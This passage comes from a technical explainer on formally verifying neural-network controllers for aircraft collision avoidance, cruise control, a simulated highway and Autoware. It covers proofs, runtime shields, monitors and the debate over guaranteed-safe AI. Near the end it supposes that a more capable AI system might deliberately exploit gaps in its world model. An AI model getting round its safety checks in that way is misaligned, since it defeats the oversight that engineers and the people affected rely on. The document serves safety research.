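| strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 22 min |
| strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 83 min |
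| strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 32 min |

In one counterexample, the network switches from advising a climb at 1,500 feet per minute to advising a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The "do not climb" network passed only with the exact filter, because the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples.

Each region is a set of inputs for which all the units keep the same mode, so one faulty area can count as many regions. The number of regions therefore does not measure how often the advice is wrong. Some of the wrong advice may also be harmless, because a later advisory could still correct it.

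The check also considers every state that satisfies the invariant, including states the system may never reach under the networks' control. This may partly explain why the result differs from Julian and Kochenderfer's positive result. They followed only encounters that begin at the edge of the system's range, assumed narrower bounds on the pilot's response and used smaller networks.

The two positive results are also narrow. The check excludes "clear of conflict", so a network that issued only that advisory would pass. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found counterexamples for the "do not climb" and "do not descend" networks too.

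### Joining the two halves of the proof

In this method, KeYmaera X proves the envelope safe, N³V checks the network, and a theorem proved on paper connects the two results. No program checks that both halves use the same condition, so an inconsistency can go unnoticed. In the printed paper, for example, the equation of motion for the cruise control subtracts the acceleration, while the safety conditions add it.

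Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, automate the connection with a language called Vehicle. An engineer writes the requirement ψ on the network once. Vehicle translates it into a training objective, into questions for the network verifier Marabou and into a statement for a general theorem prover. The prover can be Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra. The whole proof has the form

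`ψ(N)  ∧  ∀f (ψ(f) → Φ(f))`

where N is the network and Φ(f) means that the system is safe with f as its controller. Marabou establishes the left half. The right half concerns every possible controller that meets the requirement, so the theorem prover needs no knowledge of the network's weights.

Their first example is a car with a position sensor that is wrong by at most 0.25, driving in a crosswind that can shift by at most 1 per time step. The car never leaves the road if the network's steering output is always within 1.25 of y − 2x, where x is the current sensor reading and y the previous one. For example, if x is 1 and y is 0.5, the output must be between −2.75 and −0.25. They proved safety for unlimited time in all four provers.

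The second example is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin using a trained network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The network's inputs are the current drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The current concentration plus the peak that the new dose would reach by itself must stay below a critical value. If each dose comes only after the previous one has peaked, this requirement ensures that the concentration never exceeds that value. The proof in Rocq has about 1,200 lines and involves reasoning about exponential decay in continuous time. It rules out an overdose in a simplified model of the body, but a network that never gave any of the drug would also meet the requirement.

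The theorem prover accepts ψ(N) as an assumption, so the result depends on Marabou and Vehicle's translation being correct. Vehicle records a fingerprint of the verified network file, and proofs in Agda and Rocq can use it to check that the file has not changed since. The method cannot yet handle the cruise control or the VerticalCAS networks. Vehicle's language can express polynomial conditions, but Daggitt and colleagues have not connected it to a verifier that accepts them.

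### Proof before use or a shield

A shield based on a known formula takes almost no computing time. The four-layer cruise control network performs about 12,500 multiplications per decision, and the monitor needs about a dozen more. The practical advantage of a proof is that no overrides occur, so passengers never feel a sudden switch to full braking. A proof also lets a certification authority assess the controller's decisions before anyone uses it.

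A shield is better suited than verification to a network that will be retrained, because every change to the weights requires a new check, though not a new proof of the envelope. The check takes minutes for the cruise control and up to five and a half hours for one VerticalCAS network. A shield works with any network and can protect a system that is still learning, when there is no finished network to verify. It also keeps a poor network safe, whereas six of the eight VerticalCAS networks failed the check.

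However, a failed check shows the engineer where the network is wrong. A shield reveals such errors only in the states that the vehicle visits. Teuber and colleagues trained another network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It completed 30,000 test steps without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Crashes required particular sequences of gusts that hardly ever occurred in the random tests.

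Network size limits proofs much more than shields. In the worst case, each additional ReLU doubles the time N³V needs, and the largest networks it has verified have 270 ReLUs. Some verifiers can handle hundreds of thousands of units, but only for tiny parts of the input space. A monitor checks only the state and the chosen action, so the computation it needs does not depend on the network. For a policy that receives camera images, a proof would have to cover every possible image and relate each one to the positions of the objects in it. The shield that Hunt and colleagues built for such a policy needs only the detected positions, although the detector's errors also affect the shield.

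Neither approach guarantees safety when the real system departs from the model. A model monitor can detect the departure, and engineers can add one to a proved network as well. But the network is a poor choice for controlling the recovery, because the verifier has checked its decisions only in states that satisfy the invariant. Suppose a gust or a patch of ice leaves the cruise control at a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 25. Full braking would reduce the collision speed to 5, but the proof does not guarantee that the network will brake at all.

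## Verified models against existing software: a highway simulator and Autoware

Most driving software comes from people who have never worked with a model in differential dynamic logic. Two studies examined how far proofs about such models apply to existing programs, namely the driving simulator highway-env and the open-source driving system Autoware.

### One lane and one other car

For its 2025 meeting, the formal methods conference ABZ set the challenge of verifying a car controlled by a neural network on a highway. The organisers supplied a written specification, the simulator highway-env and neural networks trained in it. Prebet and colleagues worked on the single-lane version.

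Their model contains the controlled car at position x_e and one other car at x_o, each of length L. When the other car is in front, the theorem is

`Init → [(other; (own ∪ ?(t < t_e + T)); correction; motion)*] (x_e + L ≤ x_o)`

The program `other` gives the car in front any acceleration that its engine and brakes allow. The controlled car then makes a decision, or makes none if its last decision, at time t_e, was less than T seconds ago. The step `correction` sets a car's acceleration to zero if the car is braking at a standstill or accelerating at the speed limit V. Init requires that the controlled car can still stop behind the car in front. The theorem holds for trips of any length, and KeYmaera X proved it in less than a minute.

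A second theorem covers a car that approaches from behind. In the 2011 cruise control, each car was responsible only for the gap ahead of it. Here the controlled car must also be able to get away from a driver who accelerates towards it. Prebet and colleagues describe the road as seen from an imaginary vehicle moving at the speed limit. From there, both cars roll backwards, and accelerating up to V looks like braking to a halt, so the earlier reasoning applies again. A car at speed v that accelerates at a falls (V − v)²/(2a) behind the imaginary vehicle before it matches its speed. The distance between the two cars' positions must therefore exceed

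L + (V − v_e)²/(2a) − (V − v_o)²/(2A)

where a is the acceleration that the controlled car can guarantee and A is the most the other car can reach. Suppose the limit is 40 m/s, both cars accelerate at 5 m/s² and are 5 m long, and the controlled car drives at 20 m/s with another car behind it at 30 m/s. The distance must then exceed 5 + 40 − 10 = 35 m.

Neither theorem covers a car trapped between one neighbour braking hard in front and another speeding up behind.

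The networks score three actions (braking, keeping the speed and accelerating), and the car takes the one with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues proved that a controller of this form refines their model if every action passes the safety condition. They then used ModelPlex to derive a formula about the network's inputs and scores. The formula serves as a monitor that replaces a forbidden action with braking, as a shield that carries out the highest-scoring permitted action, and as the condition that the verifier N³V checks for all inputs.

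### A brake command that speeds the car up

The proof did not apply to the networks supplied with the challenge. According to the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration, each command instead raised or lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller brought the car to that speed. If a car drives at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s, so the car accelerates. Prebet and colleagues found this by examining the networks' setup by hand.

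They switched the simulator to a mode in which commands set the acceleration directly, and trained a new network. The new network drove flawlessly in the simulator's normal traffic, but in 3.6 hours N³V found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network made unsafe decisions. Runs that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop.

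Prebet and colleagues trace the network's mistakes to its training. The other cars in highway-env follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from research on traffic jams, and rarely brake hard. The simulated brakes always work at full strength, although the specification allows weaker ones. The starting positions also seem to come from a narrow range. None of this contradicts the safety theorem, because the model permits gentle traffic and strong brakes. But training only under these conditions hardly ever exposes the network to situations in which the safety condition matters.

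The researchers then ran 1,000 tests in which the car in front made an emergency stop and the controlled car had only the weakest permitted brakes. The controlled car crashed in 996 of them when the network drove it alone. With the monitor or the shield, it never crashed, and the average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

The theorem does not fully explain this result. In early trials, highway-env differed so much from the model's equations that the model monitor in Justified Speculative Control would have switched the shield off in most states. The researchers replaced this monitor with a check that the car was in a state that satisfies the invariant. They also had to loosen that check, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above the limit. Without the model monitor, nothing establishes that the simulated motion meets the theorem's assumptions, so the evidence for the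 shield in this simulator is mainly the 1,000 runs without a crash.

### Crashes under full braking

Prebet and colleagues trained a second network under harsher conditions. In every control cycle, a car had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop, and 80% of the runs started in states from which the controlled car could still avoid a crash. They also simplified the task by fixing the braking at 5 m/s², and used a smaller network with two layers of 16 units. This network had no crashes in 1,000 tests with hard-braking traffic.

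N³V still found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. Starting from these, the simulator produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops, which shows that 1,000 random tests can miss many unsafe situations. The totals are not evidence that the second network was worse than the first, because this check included up to five cars and regions vary in size.

In 181 of the cases with normal traffic and 40 with emergency stops, the car crashed even if it braked fully, which the theorem rules out. These crashes came from the simulator's use of Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats the speed as constant during each one. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 30 m/s needs 90 m to stop. With ten steps per second, Euler's method gives 91.5 m, and with a hundred it gives 90.15 m. If a stationary car is 91 m ahead, the coarser calculation produces a collision that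 would not happen on a road. Smaller time steps removed these crashes, but nearly all of those caused by the network's decisions remained.

Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct throughout, but they acknowledge that in other projects the model may be wrong. The correct braking distance can be determined mathematically, but for the brake command they relied on the challenge's written specification, which many projects don't have.

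### The controller in Autoware

Autoware is a complete driving system with separate stages for perception, planning and control. Developers use it for research, prototypes and vehicles on real roads. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) examined the component that follows a planned path. The component receives the path as a list of waypoints, each with a position and a target speed, and calculates the steering angle and acceleration.

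A direct model of this component contains trigonometric functions, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. Ishii therefore adapted the verified robot model from *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*. It keeps the vehicle at the origin and lets the waypoint move towards it:

```
ctrl   ≡  k := *; ?Feas; a := *; ?Go
plant  ≡  t := 0; {x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a, t′ = 1
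                   &  t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
```

The waypoint is x metres ahead of the vehicle and y metres to its left. The curvature k is one divided by the radius of the turn. Feas accepts a curvature if the resulting arc passes within roughly ε of the waypoint. For a waypoint 20 m ahead and 2 m to the left, the exact arc has a radius of 101 m, and with ε = 0.2 m any radius from about 92 to 112 m is acceptable. Go accepts an acceleration if it leaves the vehicle enough distance to bring its speed into the target range.

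Ishii proved a safety and a liveness property in KeYmaera X:

- **Safety:** In every run, the vehicle stays within a band of width ε around the arc. Whenever it is within ε of the waypoint, its speed is in the target range.
- **Liveness:** While the vehicle is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of accelerations takes it to within ε of the waypoint at an acceptable speed, provided that no new waypoint changes the curvature.

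The liveness property establishes only that suitable accelerations exist, and Autoware's controller may choose others. The safety property does not cover collisions, so a vehicle that follows its waypoints into a parked lorry still satisfies it.

To connect the robot model with Autoware, Ishii wrote a second model that describes the component more closely and proved on paper that the robot model can reproduce the second model's motion. The proof holds as long as the starting state satisfies the initial condition and every choice of steering and acceleration passes Feas and Go. Ishii relied on monitoring to check whether the real program meets these conditions. He changed the component to publish the necessary data, recorded simulated drives and checked the recordings with a script. The monitors are hand-written, and no proof links the second model to Autoware's code.

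### What the Autoware monitors found

Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using a simple simulator and AWSIM, which calculates the motion with a game engine. The script cut each recording into overlapping windows that end when the vehicle reaches or passes its first waypoint. The table shows the results for tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s.

| Windows | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
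|---|---|---|
| initial condition not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| all conditions met, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| all conditions met, waypoint missed | 0% | 0% |
| a later condition broken, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| a later condition broken, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The zeros held for all 42 combinations of tolerances, as the safety theorem predicts, because a vehicle that stays close to an arc through the waypoint cannot pass the waypoint at a distance. We can conclude little from this about vehicles that stop too early, since Ishii excluded windows that did not cover the whole way to the waypoint. Another 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no recordings because planning or control failed. Failures in AWSIM were more common on turns with a radius under 5 m, but their exact cause is unclear.

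With a tolerance of 0.05 m instead of 0.2 m, the share of windows that met all conditions and reached the waypoint fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. Ishii concludes that Autoware reaches its waypoints to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 m/s. Ishii chose the tolerances that best fit the recordings, so these figures describe how the software drove on the tested routes and are not proved limits.

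The model's limits on acceleration and timing also come from the recordings. The controller is supposed to limit its acceleration commands to 1 m/s² in either direction, but the recordings contain values up to 2.5 m/s². Ishii set the limit in the model to 1.5 m/s² to include most of the recorded values. The longest control step in the model is 0.03 s, the longest that Ishii observed, although the software's settings allow 0.06 s.

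### From physics to code

A proof applies to a real vehicle only if the model includes everything the vehicle and its surroundings can physically do, the monitors follow from the model, and the code chooses only actions that the monitors accept. Both studies found that some of these conditions were not met.

| Link | highway-env | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| physics to model | Euler's method causes crashes under full braking; speeds leave the permitted range | fewer windows meet the conditions in the more realistic simulator |
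| model to monitor | researchers had to drop the comparison with the equations of motion | no error found, but the monitors are hand-written |
| monitor to code | "brake" can accelerate the car; both trained networks choose forbidden actions | recorded accelerations exceed the controller's own limit; 6.8% and 11.5% of windows break a later condition |

Both studies used a simulator in place of the physical world, so neither tested whether the model fits a real road. In the highway study, the comparison with the equations failed because of the way the simulator moves vehicles, so the problem at the middle link began at the first link. The table omits the gentle traffic in highway-env because it impaired only what the networks learned and broke no link.

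### Should AI systems in general need such a proof?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI systems in general, with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the highway study, the two-car program is the world model, the minimum distance is the specification, and KeYmaera X and N³V together act as the verifier.

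Critics doubt that anyone can build a trustworthy world model for an open environment. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. A commenter on the essay argues that a programmer can prove that a program does what it should, but not that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The specification for that proof would have to describe every system the program might affect. Even *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists verified world models as a research goal, notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

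Nora Ammann, who works on a funded version of the proposal, answered its critics in early 2025 with *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that a world model must be sound but not necessarily exact, where sound means that it allows for whatever happens in the world. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. If observations contradict the model, a runtime monitor switches control to a backup. Ammann considers the approach suitable for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots.

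Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected in the comments that the proposal's supporters refer to closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but to advanced AI to argue that it is necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also wrote that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, and asked for a demonstration project.

The highway study is a small demonstration of a sound model in Ammann's sense. The model allows the car in front to do anything within its physical limits, and the reported discrepancies came from the size of a time step and the meaning of a command, not from driver behaviour the model had overlooked. This partly supports the critics, because the model failed to match even a closed program whose every line the researchers could read. But comparing the program with an explicit model also exposed faults that ordinary tests of the networks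 had missed, which supports Ammann.

A proof in dL holds only under certain conditions, so it makes sense to monitor those conditions while the system runs. But monitoring has little value if the conditions are false most of the time, as they were in highway-env.

A monitor can also fail to detect that a model is wrong. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI agents whose own actions produce data that seem to confirm their mistaken beliefs. The paper is about agents' beliefs rather than models written by engineers, but a monitor is similarly limited by the data that the system's actions produce, as when coasting gave the car no data about its brakes.

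Some researchers want to remove the gap between model and simulator by using one program for both. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes such programs and acknowledges that errors can still enter through the specification and perception. For the highway car, a single program would have prevented the disagreement over braking distances, but somebody would still have had to decide what "brake" should mean. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026), Zou adds that a model used for safety needs explicit conditions under which its claims hold, such as good visibility, and that accurate predictions alone do not provide them.

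Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied to Dickson that engineers should design systems to be verifiable from the start. The Autoware study cannot test this claim, because Autoware was not designed for verification. The proof added later covered only one component, which was checked after the drive, and the proof's conditions held in about four-fifths of the windows.

Neither study addresses the hardest cases in the dispute, such as effects on people's minds or on living organisms, and neither involves an AI system that looks for gaps in its world model. The highway networks made unsafe decisions because they had learned too little. A more capable system might exploit such gaps deliberately.

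The demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for is now less likely to come first from vehicles or power grids. *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started and Ammann now directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on software that controls physical systems and moved the programme's focus to cybersecurity. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI has advanced faster than expected and that results come sooner in information technology. ARIA did not give failed world models as the reason for the change.

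Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI has become less likely. Ammann expects AI agents to make proofs much faster to produce, leaving people to check the specifications and assumptions. In the highway study, KeYmaera X already needed less than two minutes for each proof, while the researchers had to find the faulty brake command by hand. In the thesis, physical systems remain a later goal, including a controller, monitor and backup whose combined behaviour engineers certify.
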